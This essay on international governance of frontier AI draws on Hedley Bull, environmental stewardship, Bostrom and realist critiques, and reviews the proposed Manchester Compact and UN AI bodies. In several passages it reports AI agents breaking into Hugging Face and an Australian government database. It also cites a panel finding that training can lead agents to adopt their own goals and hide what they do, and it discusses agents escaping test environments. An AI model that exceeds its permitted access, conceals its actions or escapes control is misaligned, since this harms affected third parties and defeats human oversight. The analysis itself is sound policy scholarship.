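On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed an agreement with both pluralist and solidarist elements. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that he wants to reach a deal at the G20 in 2027, when Britain takes over its presidency. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), this "Manchester Compact" would have four guardrails. Each has a version that pluralists could accept and one that only solidarists would.

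| Guardrail | Pluralist version | Solidarist version |
|---|---|---|
| Human oversight: AI does what people want, and they can step in when it goes wrong | Each government controls the AI on its own territory as it thinks best | Every developer must pass the same test of control |
| Disclosure: developers report incidents, and governments and the public hear about the risks | Governments warn one another of accidents | Every country's developers tell the public what they know |
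| Independent checks: experts can examine how developers manage the risks | Each government picks experts and keeps their findings | Experts apply a common standard and share their findings |
| Shared benefit: AI serves science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors | Governments cooperate against terrorists and criminals | Governments accept a duty to build AI for the public good |

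Burnham's central principle is that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". Almost any government could sign this, because each can claim to be in control already. The principle would also allow a state to gain a decisive advantage and dominate the others, as long as the AI system it used obeyed it. For the principle to restrain developers, governments would have to agree on what counts as control and on what happens to a system that doesn't meet that standard.

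The G20 governments would also need a test that works. The AI Security Institute (2026) briefed Burnham in a letter on 29 November. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) quotes the institute's warning that there are "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently acts as its developers intend. If that is right, the governments would have to choose between a strict version of the guardrail on oversight, which would forbid much present development, and a lenient version, which would allow nearly all of it.

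Disclosure is probably the easiest part to agree on. A rule that governments report incidents to each other is thin, like those already described. Informing the public is more demanding, especially in countries that censor bad news, but governments could start by reporting to each other and leave public disclosure for later. Independent checks are the most solidarist part and the most useful against unsafe development. Britain has not yet publicly settled who would choose the experts, whether they could enter a laboratory uninvited, or what would happen after a bad result. The AI Security Institute is due to publish details of proposed standards before the G20 meeting in Miami.

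Britain's own arrangements do not go as far as the strong version of its proposal. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that the AI Security Institute has no legal power to make companies share their models and relies on their goodwill. AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute. In October the institute wrote that it was not seeking to impose requirements on developers. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government wants an international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law.

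Britain could require independent checks of one leading laboratory now, since Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. There is a case for waiting, because Britain has few frontier developers and a strict national law might drive work elsewhere. But other governments may wonder why they should accept in a compact what Britain has not yet required of companies at home.

Burnham's offer, made almost in passing, to open the institute's expertise to other countries best fits the idea of consensual solidarism. A government that lacked good inspectors, or wanted to reassure its neighbours, could invite British ones. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that ten other countries have set up similar bodies, often with British help. If these institutes used the same tests and published comparable results, they could create a common standard without a world inspectorate, though their findings would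 restrain development only if governments acted on them.

Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) concludes that Britain needs the United States and China to take part. A compact without them would have little effect on frontier development. If they join, the final text will probably lean pluralist, because China insists on each country's digital sovereignty and President Trump has rejected robust regulation. Such a compact would still be worth having for accidents, but it would leave the control of unsafe development largely to the governments of the countries where it takes place.

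### Would common standards license the strong to intervene?

Critics of solidarism fear that strong states will use common standards as an excuse to coerce weak ones. In 2011 the Security Council authorised force to protect civilians in Libya, and NATO's campaign ended with the overthrow of the government. Russia and China had let the resolution pass, and they later pointed to Libya when they blocked action over Syria. Iraq is a closer precedent for AI, because a government asked to open its data centres to inspectors would remember what happened there. UN inspectors searched the country for banned weapons in the 1990s, and American newspapers reported in 1999 that the United States had used the inspections to spy. In 2003 the United States invaded over weapons that inspectors had not found and that turned out not to exist.

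Pluralism began partly as a defence against claims to act for everyone. In the symposium on Buzan's book, Yongjin Zhang recalls that the system of separate sovereign states undermined the Pope's universal authority, and that pluralism was then the progressive position. A body that spoke for humanity about AI could also become oppressive if one or two governments controlled it.

Solidarists reply first that an inspection is not an intervention if the state has agreed to it and the same rules apply to the inspectors' own countries. Where states do consider coercion, Wheeler's tests would rule out most of it, because a suspicion about a training run is not yet a supreme emergency and force would rarely be the last resort. But the tests fit AI awkwardly, since it might be too late to act by the time an emergency was plain to everyone.

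Tonny Brems Knudsen, another contributor to the symposium, offers a better model in the International Criminal Court. Each state is first responsible for prosecuting its own war criminals, and the court can step in, under specified conditions, only if the state fails. An AI agreement could let each government supervise its own laboratories and bring in outsiders when a government was unwilling or unable. This would respect sovereignty in most cases. But the court can take years to establish that a state has failed, while developers can finish a training run in months. An AI body would need a quicker signal that a government had failed, such as a missed inspection or an unreported incident.

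Knudsen observes that states also break pluralist rules, including the ban on taking territory, and hardly anyone concludes that those rules should be abandoned. Pluralism does not exclude force either, since Bull accepted war to preserve the balance of power. An attack on a rival's data centre would do as much damage whether a government justified it in the name of that balance or of humanity.

With frontier AI, powerful states may also abuse common standards in a different way. In most humanitarian interventions, powerful states have entered weak ones. But the most dangerous AI laboratories are in the United States and China, and nobody is going to enter them by force. The more likely injustice is that the two countries would impose inspections on everyone else and exempt themselves, much as the recognised nuclear powers accept international inspection only by choice.

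## The case for a new institution modelled on environmental stewardship

Governments would agree on common standards for AI more easily if they already felt that they owed the rest of the world some care over what their laboratories build. Most governments now accept such a duty towards the natural environment, although hardly any did in 1900. Robert Falkner and Barry Buzan, both of the London School of Economics, think this change gave international society a new primary institution, environmental stewardship. States that came to accept this duty might also come to accept one for frontier AI.

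### How a new primary institution forms

To show that a new primary institution has emerged, Falkner and Buzan (2019), in *The emergence of environmental stewardship as a primary institution*, trace four developments:

1. A norm enters the moral order of international society, so that governments generally accept a duty and feel they must explain themselves if they neglect it.
2. States create secondary institutions around the norm, such as treaties and international organisations.
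3. The norm becomes embedded in how states are constituted and how they behave, for example in their ministries, laws and budgets.
4. The norm changes what older primary institutions, such as sovereignty and diplomacy, mean in practice.

Treaties are the easiest of these to count, but treaties alone do not make a primary institution. In *Environmentalism and Global International Society* (2021), Falkner gives human rights as an example of a norm that has had difficulty gaining that status, even though states have signed many human rights treaties.

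It may be hard to tell how established a new institution is while it is still forming. Falkner (2012), in *Global environmentalism and the greening of international society*, argued that a primary institution of environmental responsibility was still emerging. By 2021 he dated its acceptance to the 1970s and its universal recognition to 1992. Any judgement made in 2026 about a similar institution for AI could also need revising.

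### From nature societies to the Paris Agreement

Environmental stewardship began with private citizens. British campaigners founded the Commons Preservation Society in 1865 to save open land, and the naturalist John Muir helped found the Sierra Club in California in 1892. From the early 1900s, campaigners and scientists repeatedly asked governments to protect nature across borders, mostly without success. When states set up the United Nations in 1945, they did not make the environment one of its core objectives.

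This changed in the 1960s. Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* (1962) alarmed readers about pesticides, while oil spills and smog added to their worry. Falkner's chapter *The Emergence of Environmental Stewardship as a Primary Institution* describes an "environmental revolution" that turned an elite concern into a mass movement, which governments had to consider at elections. About 20 million Americans took part in the first Earth Day in 1970, and the United States opened its Environmental Protection Agency that December.

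States took up the norm at a UN conference in Stockholm in 1972, where they declared that protecting and improving the human environment was the duty of all governments. The Soviet Union and most of its allies stayed away in a dispute over East Germany's status. Many developing countries attended but suspected that rich countries would use environmental rules to keep them poor. The conference declaration confirmed that each state had the right to exploit its own resources but was responsible for damage it caused beyond its borders. Later that year the General Assembly created the UN Environment Programme.

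The norm took another twenty years to become universal. By the Rio Earth Summit of 1992, the idea of sustainable development had made it easier for poorer countries to accept environmental duties without giving up growth. Governments at Rio signed conventions on climate change and biodiversity. Environment ministries, which had barely existed before 1970, became a normal part of government. In Paris in 2015, nearly every country agreed to set its own target for cutting greenhouse gases and to report on its progress.

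Older institutions changed as environmental stewardship developed. Governments still claim sovereignty over their forests and power stations, but few now deny that pollution from them concerns others. Scientists and campaigners attend diplomatic negotiations, and governments have created markets in permits to emit carbon. States took on the role of steward themselves, although Bull, according to Falkner, had treated environmentalism as a force that would make the states system obsolete if it succeeded.

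The United States has since contested the norm more than any other large country. It signed the Kyoto Protocol on emissions in 1998 but never ratified it. It left the Paris Agreement in November 2020, rejoined in February 2021 and left again in January 2026. That month President Trump ordered US withdrawal from the 1992 climate convention and from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science. No other country had left the Paris Agreement by then, which fits Falkner and Buzan's expectation that environmental stewardship would last. But the norm has less force when the second-largest emitter openly rejects the main treaties that express it.

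### Ozone and climate

Ozone and climate show how much the effect of a universal norm can vary. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer that protects life from ultraviolet light. British scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica in 1985, and governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol two years later. Rich countries ended almost all CFC production by 1996 and developing countries by 2010. Every UN member has joined the protocol, and they have phased out about 99% of the ozone-depleting substances it controls.

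Almost every state also joined the 1992 climate convention, yet carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels rose by more than 60%, from about 23 billion tonnes in 1990 to more than 37 billion in 2024. They might have risen further without the convention and the Paris Agreement, but governments that professed the same duty nearly eliminated another kind of pollution.

The contrast has several causes, and frontier AI resembles ozone in some respects and climate in others.

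| | Ozone | Climate | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who would have to change | A few dozen chemical companies | Nearly every business and household | A handful of companies, mostly in two countries |
| Substitutes | Available at modest cost | Cheap for electricity, harder for steel and aviation | None with the same abilities |
| How outsiders detect a breach | Measuring gases in the air | Satellites and national accounts | Difficult without access to the laboratory |
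| What a lone cheater gains | Modest profits | Cheaper energy | Possibly a military lead |

The small number of producers is the most encouraging similarity to the ozone case. The American company DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, came to support a phase-out when it expected to sell the replacements. AI companies have no comparable replacement to sell. If researchers found a safer method of training equally capable systems at a similar cost, companies would have much less reason to resist a ban on the dangerous method.

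The Montreal Protocol was also well designed. Its members restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, and rich members paid poorer ones to switch to substitutes. Members could also tighten the timetable for substances the treaty already covered without ratifying a new one. An AI agreement would need a provision like this even more, since a limit written for this year's models might be irrelevant to next year's.

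The comparison between AI and environmental stewardship is weakest on detection. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of the banned gas CFC-11 were rising again, and the next year others traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions then fell sharply. The scientists who traced the emissions did not need China's permission because they used air sampled in South Korea and Japan, but air samples cannot reveal an unsafe training run.

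Great powers have not taken on environmental duties to match their power. China and the United States produce roughly 45% of the world's carbon dioxide emissions. Under the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities", which states adopted at Rio, developed countries have greater responsibilities than developing ones, and China, the largest emitter, counts as developing. An LSE article on the great powers and climate change describes Falkner's account of a moment when the leading powers seemed about to agree terms among themselves and then ask everyone else to ratify them. No lasting system of management followed. Falkner, Buzan and other contributors to a volume on the subject found that great powers help to write environmental rules but often fail to provide the leadership to make them work. Matching special responsibilities with great-power privileges has proved hard, and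 the powers disagree deeply about who should do what. This is discouraging for efforts to restrain AI, because AI development is even more concentrated in the same two countries.

### The International AI Safety Report

AI stewardship would oblige each state to ensure that AI systems built on its territory do not endanger people anywhere. Governments and the UN have already created several bodies that could support this norm.

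The International AI Safety Report is the oldest. Governments commissioned it at the first AI safety summit, held in Britain in 2023, and the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio leads it. It summarises the evidence on what general-purpose AI can do, what could go wrong and how developers might reduce the risks, but does not recommend policies. An interim version appeared in May 2024, followed by full reports in January 2025 and February 2026. More than 100 experts contributed to the second full report, including an advisory panel nominated by about thirty countries, the European Union, the OECD and the UN. China took part, but the United States, which had backed the first report, declined to back the second.

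The first full report described an "evidence dilemma": governments that wait for strong evidence of a danger may act too late, but those that act early may impose useless or harmful rules. Climate scientists faced a milder version because carbon dioxide accumulates over decades, whereas a report on AI can be out of date soon after its authors finish checking it.

### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

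In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a body of 40 experts, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting open to all states. The UN's record of that session shows broad support from developing countries and the European Union. The panel assesses AI's opportunities and risks, while governments use the Dialogue to discuss policy and look for consensus. Neither can make binding decisions, and both cover only non-military AI.

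The UN picked the panel's members from more than 2,600 candidates, as Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* reports. They serve in a personal capacity until February 2029. The United States had let the founding resolution pass by consensus, but in February 2026 it demanded a recorded vote on the appointments. According to the UN's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026), 117 states voted in favour, the United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The American delegate called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate. Newsday noted that America's European and Asian allies voted in favour, along with China and Russia.

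The Korea Times (2026) describes the panel as intended to be to AI what the IPCC is to environmental policy, but the two work quite differently. Tony Oweke, who represented developing countries in the UN's AI negotiations, explains in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that the IPCC takes six or seven years to produce each assessment and governments approve its summaries. The AI panel reports every year, can issue shorter briefs in between, and has no assembly of governments above it. Developing countries wanted governments to have a larger role, but richer countries opposed this.

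The panel's speed is an advantage. Reuters' *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns* (2026) reports the panel's finding that the complexity of the tasks AI can do doubles every four to seven months. At that rate, complexity grows roughly three- to eightfold between yearly reports and would double at least ten times over a six-year IPCC cycle. But governments find it hard to disown a summary they have approved line by line, and none has approved the AI panel's conclusions in this way. The panel's independence from industry is also open to question, since four of its 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies.

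The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first findings, the *Preliminary Report*, on 1 July 2026. The report covers seven areas, from science and the economy to human rights and security, and its central warning is that safeguards are not keeping pace with what AI can do. The experts had three months to write it (Xinhua, *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system*, 2026). Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, objects that the panel defines AI without mentioning the people who design and train it. This matters for stewardship because a duty needs someone to perform it, and environmental rules would have achieved little if they had treated pollution as something nobody caused.

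A much more specific brief in September dealt with the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents that summer. Bengio, who co-chairs the panel, says in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) that three conditions for losing control had come together in a real system: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. The panel concluded that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals and hide what they do, but it did not predict a severe loss of control. It gave every government the same account of the incident in about two months, and no earlier UN body had done anything comparable for AI.

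The Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6–7 July. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* gives the co-chairs' count of more than 3,000 participants and delegations from 163 countries. Liu Bai (2026), writing on the Chinese news site Guancha, cites a Christian Science Monitor report that the United States sent only an assistant-secretary-level official from the Commerce Department, while China sent a high-level delegation.

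UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four areas of convergence identified by the co-chairs: AI promises much but carries risks; countries are divided by unequal computing power, data and skills; human rights, and children in particular, need protection; and nobody can govern AI alone. A government could accept all four without asking a frontier developer to change anything. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), written by three legal scholars, found little common ground in the national statements except on access to AI. The European Union, Australia and Uruguay grounded their positions in human rights law, while the joint statement by the Group of 77 developing countries and China did not mention human rights.

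Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) concludes that the UN process cannot impose binding limits on the United States or China, but can help other countries make their rules compatible. Costa Rica proposed that interested states agree by 2027 on shared terms, comparable categories of risk and a common way to report incidents. These aims are modest, but so were those of the first ozone treaty, the Vienna Convention of 1985, which mainly committed governments to do research and exchange information. The limits came two years later.

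### How far AI stewardship has come

Secondary institutions for AI stewardship already exist, but states have not yet agreed on the norm. Governments do care about the subject. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) reports that 128 of 194 speakers in the General Assembly's September 2026 debate raised AI, up from five speakers four years earlier. Many leaders also say that humans must stay in control. But states have made no declaration about frontier AI equivalent to the one at Stockholm, which placed a duty to protect the environment on every government.

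The United States is promoting a different idea. In February 2026, AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026) reported that Kratsios, the White House science adviser, rejected any global governance of AI. In June, an American official unveiled a Declaration on AI Opportunity, which IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026) describes as urging governments to see AI mainly as an opportunity rather than something to restrict. The opponents of 1972 were mostly poorer countries, and money and the promise of growth helped win them over. The United States already leads in AI, so others have less to offer it.

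Secondary institutions for governing AI exist, but they are weak. Chatham House cites the UN panel's count of more than 40 types of AI governance instrument, most of them voluntary and many run by companies. They resemble the climate regime's research and reporting arrangements, but have no equivalent of its treaty.

The third development, the embedding of the norm in states, exists only in fragments so far. The AI safety institutes in Britain and elsewhere resemble the environment agencies that governments set up around 1970. But an environment agency can usually fine a factory, while the British institute depends on companies' goodwill. The two leading states have not slowed their own companies either.

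Older institutions show faint signs of change. On 23 September 2026 the UN Security Council held its first meeting on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of control. France argued that the subject belonged there because AI makes it easier to obtain knowledge useful for cyber, biological and chemical attacks. The scientific panel has suggested that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security. If states came to agree, the meaning of sovereignty over a data centre would begin to change. At present, no leading AI power accepts that other countries may object to a lawful training run on its soil.

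### Whether AI can follow the same path

Harm from AI already crosses borders, as pollution does. On the day of the Security Council meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government health statistics database. Australians had no say in how OpenAI tested its agents, just as Swedes had no say in the British power stations whose emissions fell on Sweden as acid rain. At Stockholm, states accepted a duty to prevent damage beyond their own territory, and that duty would extend naturally to a case like Australia's.

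Scientists also have a similar part to play in AI and environmental governance. Most people cannot see ozone thinning or judge whether a model is deceiving its testers, so they depend on experts whom both sides of a dispute can trust. But much of the best evidence about frontier models stays inside the companies that build them, whereas Molina and Rowland could publish everything they knew about CFCs. An expert body does not guarantee agreement either. Dawn reported that countries meeting in China in early 2025 could not agree whether the IPCC should finish its next assessment in time for a 2028 review of climate action, and that American envoys did not attend.

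Pressure from below exists, though it is not yet as strong as the environmental movement was in 1970. In March 2023 thousands of people, including Bengio, signed an open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of their most powerful systems for at least six months, but the laboratories carried on. Falkner's history suggests that this early failure means little, since environmental campaigners failed for decades before they succeeded. His account also suggests that AI campaigners would need to persuade voters in the United States, and people with influence in China, where open campaigning is much harder, because the environmental norm first took hold in the domestic politics of the most industrialised countries, which had most of the factories. Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, finds that although companies and civil society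 groups join AI negotiations, governments still make the decisions.

The strongest reason to doubt the analogy is AI's military importance. Falkner points out that states did not accept environmental duties to steady the balance of power, and those duties mostly did not affect it. Banning CFCs in spray cans, for example, did not weaken a country's navy. Where environmental rules might have affected the armed forces, governments often made exceptions, as when the Kyoto Protocol left out emissions from many military operations abroad. The UN has tried to avoid the problem by discussing military AI separately. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare 2026) describes the first such UN meeting, an "informal exchange" in Geneva in June 2026. *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* (Geopolitechs) reports that both powers stayed out of another effort.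 Separate talks make it easier for states to attend, but military and civilian AI are hard to separate because a hospital and an army may want the same model.

Time is the other serious obstacle. More than a century passed between the first environmental societies and Stockholm. Even ozone, the great success, took 22 years from the first scientific warning to the end of most CFC production in rich countries. If an AI lead compounds, or if people lose control of a system within the next few years, a norm that matures in the 2040s will not help. A frightening accident might shorten the process, as the ozone hole probably did, but it would have to be bad enough to change minds while still leaving time to act.

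Supporters of AI stewardship might therefore do better to copy the ozone regime than to wait for a general duty to develop. They would need to find AI's equivalent of CFCs, a specific dangerous practice that developers could give up with little loss. One candidate is testing unreleased agents on computers with a route to the open internet, since an agent that escapes from such a test can reach other people's systems. A ban would inconvenience each company but do little to reduce its lead, so rivals could accept it more easily than a cap on training. Outsiders would still struggle to detect a violation until an agent escaped.

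## The case that these institutions will be bypassed

A balance of power, joint management and a duty of stewardship all rely on governments that can control what happens on their territory and will sometimes restrain their own behaviour. Some sceptics think a technology could become so easy to misuse that no government could contain it. Others think governments abandon institutions when survival is at stake, or that decisions about AI have already passed to companies.

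### Bostrom's vulnerable world

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put any back. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

Bostrom asks what would have happened if making a nuclear bomb had required only a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Governments could have closed physics departments and confiscated window panes, but sooner or later the secret would have leaked or someone abroad would have rediscovered it. People would then have destroyed many cities. Bostrom thinks we were lucky that a real bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce.

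His hypothesis is that, if technological development continues, some set of capabilities will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world sufficiently leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global GDP that lasts over a decade. The default condition has three features:

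1. States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for a small group to do something that almost everyone opposes.
2. No reliable mechanism solves global coordination problems, particularly when vital national security interests are involved.
3. Motives vary widely. Many actors pursue their own interests, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at a high cost to themselves.

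Bull thought international anarchy was bearable partly because states keep order at home. If any physics student could destroy a city, that order would break down even in a well-run country at peace with its neighbours.

Bull would have accepted that nothing guarantees cooperation between states. He thought order could survive broken treaties and occasional wars because states usually recover, but a vulnerable world might not. His institutions also depend on parties wanting to survive and keep what they have, so they cannot restrain someone who wants neither.

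Some invented numbers show how demanding the problem is. Suppose a million people could cause a catastrophe, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of doing so in a given year. The chance of at least one catastrophe that year is about 63%. If the police stopped 99 out of every 100 attempts, which most interior ministers would consider an excellent result, the chance would fall to about 1% a year, but it would still be 39% over fifty years.

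Bostrom also describes vulnerabilities other than easy mass destruction. The table lists his examples, with possible AI equivalents and remedies that go beyond his text.

| Vulnerability | Bostrom's example | Possible AI equivalent | What might help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1: a few people can cause mass destruction | Easy nuclear bombs | A small group uses a model to design a pathogen | Policing, and limits on who has the means |
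| Type 2a: powerful actors have reasons to do something devastating | A nuclear first strike that is safe for the attacker | Rivals race despite the risk of losing control | Limits that each side can check |
| Type 2b: many small harms add up | Much worse global warming | Many companies each hand a little more control to AI | Rules that cover everyone |
| Type 0: a hidden risk surprises everyone | A physics experiment that destroys the planet | Developers wrongly agree that a system is safe | Better science |

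The race to build frontier AI resembles one of Bostrom's harder cases. In 1942, Manhattan Project scientists worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, but their calculations showed that it would not. Bostrom supposes instead that they had found a 1% chance of igniting it, and that ruling this out would have taken ten more years of study. They might still have gone ahead, for fear that Hitler would get the bomb first. A trustworthy agreement could have helped in that case, but it would not help with a Type 0 vulnerability, which Bostrom defines as one where even well-coordinated actors would choose to proceed. A world government could make that mistake as easily as two rival states.

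### How far the hypothesis applies to AI

Bostrom says it is an open question whether his hypothesis is true, but he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He also describes partial protections that would not require a world government. For example, a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so laboratories would not need their own synthesis machines. In the example above, reducing the number of capable people from a million to a thousand would cut the annual risk to 0.1%, even if policing did not improve.

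Developers of frontier AI need huge data centres and chips that very few factories can make, so governments can find the places where the work happens. But a finished model is much easier to spread than to build. *The AI power paradox* (Bremmer and Suleyman, 2023) notes that three years after OpenAI released GPT-3, open-source teams had matched its performance with models less than one-sixtieth the size. Bull's institutions might therefore control who builds the most capable systems but still fail to stop people from misusing capabilities that were at the frontier a few years earlier.

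National governments could do much of the extra policing themselves, but all of them would have to do it, because a pathogen made in one careless country could spread to the others. This is a demanding solidarist standard, and Bostrom is right that states have no reliable way to ensure that every government meets it.

### Bull's objections to world government

Bostrom thinks a general ability to stabilise a vulnerable world would require far stronger policing and global governance, though he says whether either is desirable also depends on other considerations. Bull doubted that a world government would be worth having even if states could agree to create one.

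He thought it would threaten the liberty of nations and individuals. A persecuted person can now try to escape to another country, but under a world government there would be nowhere else to go. He also did not think it would necessarily bring peace. Hostile communities that could have left each other alone as separate states might fight a civil war over who controlled their shared government. A world authority over AI would give them more to fight over, since whoever captured it would control both the most capable systems and the surveillance that kept everyone else from building them.

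In his reply to Bostrom, which is also titled *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson observes that Bostrom has consistently pointed out future problems where more governance could help. A fair comparison would also count the catastrophes that more governance could cause, such as a permanent tyranny.

Bull's objections describe the drawbacks of a world government but do not show that the world can do without one. Bostrom's reply to this kind of worry is that even people highly suspicious of surveillance would presumably accept much more of it if it were necessary to prevent the occasional destruction of whole regions. He is probably right. The disagreement is mainly about how likely such destruction is and whether narrower measures could prevent it.

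### The realist critique

Realists doubt that institutions would work even if governments were the only parties that mattered. In *The False Promise of International Institutions* (1994), the American political scientist John Mearsheimer argued that institutions basically reflect the distribution of power. In his view, great powers create institutions for their own purposes, and the institutions have little independent effect on what those powers do.

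Mearsheimer argued that states find it hard to cooperate because they fear that others will cheat and because they care about who gains more, since a partner that gains more may later be a stronger enemy. He complained that liberal writers had an answer to cheating but had mostly ignored relative gains. Frontier AI makes both problems worse, because a government cannot easily see what a rival is training, and if leads in AI compound, a small difference in gains could become a large one. On this view, Washington and Beijing may well sign an agreement on AI, but only if it restricts nothing that either thinks it needs.

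Bull's theory is less exposed to this criticism than it looks, because Mearsheimer was writing mainly about organizations that states deliberately create, such as NATO. Bull's institutions include the balance of power and war, which realists expect to last. In his foreword to the 2002 edition of *The Anarchical Society*, Andrew Hurrell writes that without a balance and stable understandings among the major powers, Bull's softer institutions, such as international law, would be "so many castles in the air". Bull still denied being a realist. He thought that even when rules do not control the use of force, they shape what states use it for and how they justify it.

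That defence saves Bull's theory but does little for AI safety. The balance of power is the institution realists trust most, and it may lead both sides to build faster.

Two treaties from 1972 are a better test of whether rules can hold when the stakes are high. In the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to leave themselves almost undefended against each other's missiles. Although this bore directly on their survival, the treaty largely held for thirty years, until the United States withdrew in 2002, when Russia was much weaker than the Soviet Union had been. The same two states also signed the Biological Weapons Convention, but the Soviet Union then built a secret biological weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people.

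Mearsheimer could point to the American withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty as proof that institutions give way when power shifts. But the treaty had affected what the superpowers built for three decades, helped by the fact that satellites could see missile defences. Compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention was harder to check, because a weapons laboratory looked much like a vaccine laboratory and the convention provided no routine inspections. The political scientist Robert Keohane argued in the 1980s that institutions help self-interested states by supplying information about what others are doing. In the earlier model of two equal states, this information matters most when the danger from each racer is 5, since each state then holds back if it is confident that the other will. Unless governments find a way to inspect training runs, an AI treaty would look more like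 the Biological Weapons Convention.

### Companies with the powers of states

Ian Bremmer, who founded the political risk firm Eurasia Group, and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, think Bull's focus on states is out of date. In *The AI power paradox* they describe a "technopolar" order in which technology companies have the kind of power in their domains that once belonged to states. Outside China, they write, a few companies decide what AI models can do, who may use them and where. They argue that governments do not understand the systems well enough to regulate them and move too slowly to catch up. Bremmer and Suleyman, who was then running an AI company, therefore want companies to attend international summits and sign any agreements on AI, though without the full rights of states.

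*Silicon Sovereigns* (Chesterman 2025) offers some support for this case, suggesting that the most important divide over AI may be between public and private power rather than between East and West or North and South. By 2022, industry had released all but three of the dozens of significant models tracked by a Stanford index. In 2021, the American government allocated $1.5 billion to academic AI research outside defence, and Google spent as much on DeepMind alone.

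Chesterman compares today's technology companies with the East India Company, which he says controlled half of world trade in the early nineteenth century and had its own army. The company's later history weakens the technopolar claim. Its privileges came from a British state charter. Parliament began to supervise it more closely in 1773, later removed its trading monopolies, and in 1858 transferred its rule over India to the Crown. A government can therefore take back power even from a company with an army, which AI laboratories lack. However, the process took Britain 85 years, and Indians suffered much of the harm caused by the delay.

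Srivastava and Bullock (2024), in *AI, Global Governance, and Digital Sovereignty*, expect companies and states to remain entangled, with neither replacing the other. States try to establish sovereignty over AI through regulation, but they also depend on private AI to carry out their own functions. The American company Nvidia, for instance, promotes its chips as a way for countries to get "sovereign AI". Srivastava and Bullock also quote a French government commission, which admitted that in AI "public power appears largely outmatched".

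The United States has more power over an American AI company than France does, because the company needs American land, electricity, courts and export licences, which the US government can withhold. The French government can keep the company out of the French market but cannot stop it from training a model in Texas. The technopolar claim is therefore much closer to the truth for countries without a frontier developer. Bremmer and Suleyman already make an exception of China, where the government has integrated technology companies into the state.

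### Bull's doubts about a new medievalism

In 1977, Bull considered something like a technopolar order. He thought sovereign states might one day give way to a secular version of medieval Europe, in which no ruler was supreme over a territory. Baaz's *International Law in a “New Medievalism”* describes how the Catholic Church had its own law and could fine or excommunicate people, while kings and feudal lords held overlapping authority over the same population. An AI company that cuts off users in many countries exercises a weak form of the Church's power to excommunicate. But Baaz stresses that the Church's role rested more on authority than on power. AI companies have less authority, and Bremmer and Suleyman concede that the companies' power may have no basis in democracy or a social contract.

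Bull considered five trends that might lead towards such an order, and *The Death of Belonging?* lists the same five: the regional integration of states, their disintegration, private international violence, transnational organisations and the technological unification of the world. He did not think they showed that sovereignty was ending. A region that integrated fully would just become a larger state, and a province that broke away would usually become a smaller one.

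Bull took seriously the fact that many governments accepted the right of some private armed groups to fight across borders, though many of those groups wanted states of their own. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face present a different problem, because nobody at OpenAI claimed a right to attack Hugging Face. A private company failed to control its own tools, and people still expected governments to deal with it.

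Bull also thought that large multinational companies had not escaped the state, since they needed its permission to operate on its territory. The political scientist Samuel Huntington had pointed out in 1973 that as such companies seek access to more countries, the permission governments can give becomes more valuable. Bull doubted that modern communications would unify the world, as some expected, because closer contact can produce new quarrels as well as a common outlook.

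Hedley Bull saw some attraction in a new medievalism, in which authorities overlap and none is sovereign, because it might avoid both the dangers of rival sovereign states and the concentration of power in a world government. But if it resembled the medieval order, he expected "more ubiquitous and continuous violence and insecurity" than states produce. If authority over AI overlapped, it could be unclear who had to shut down a dangerous system.

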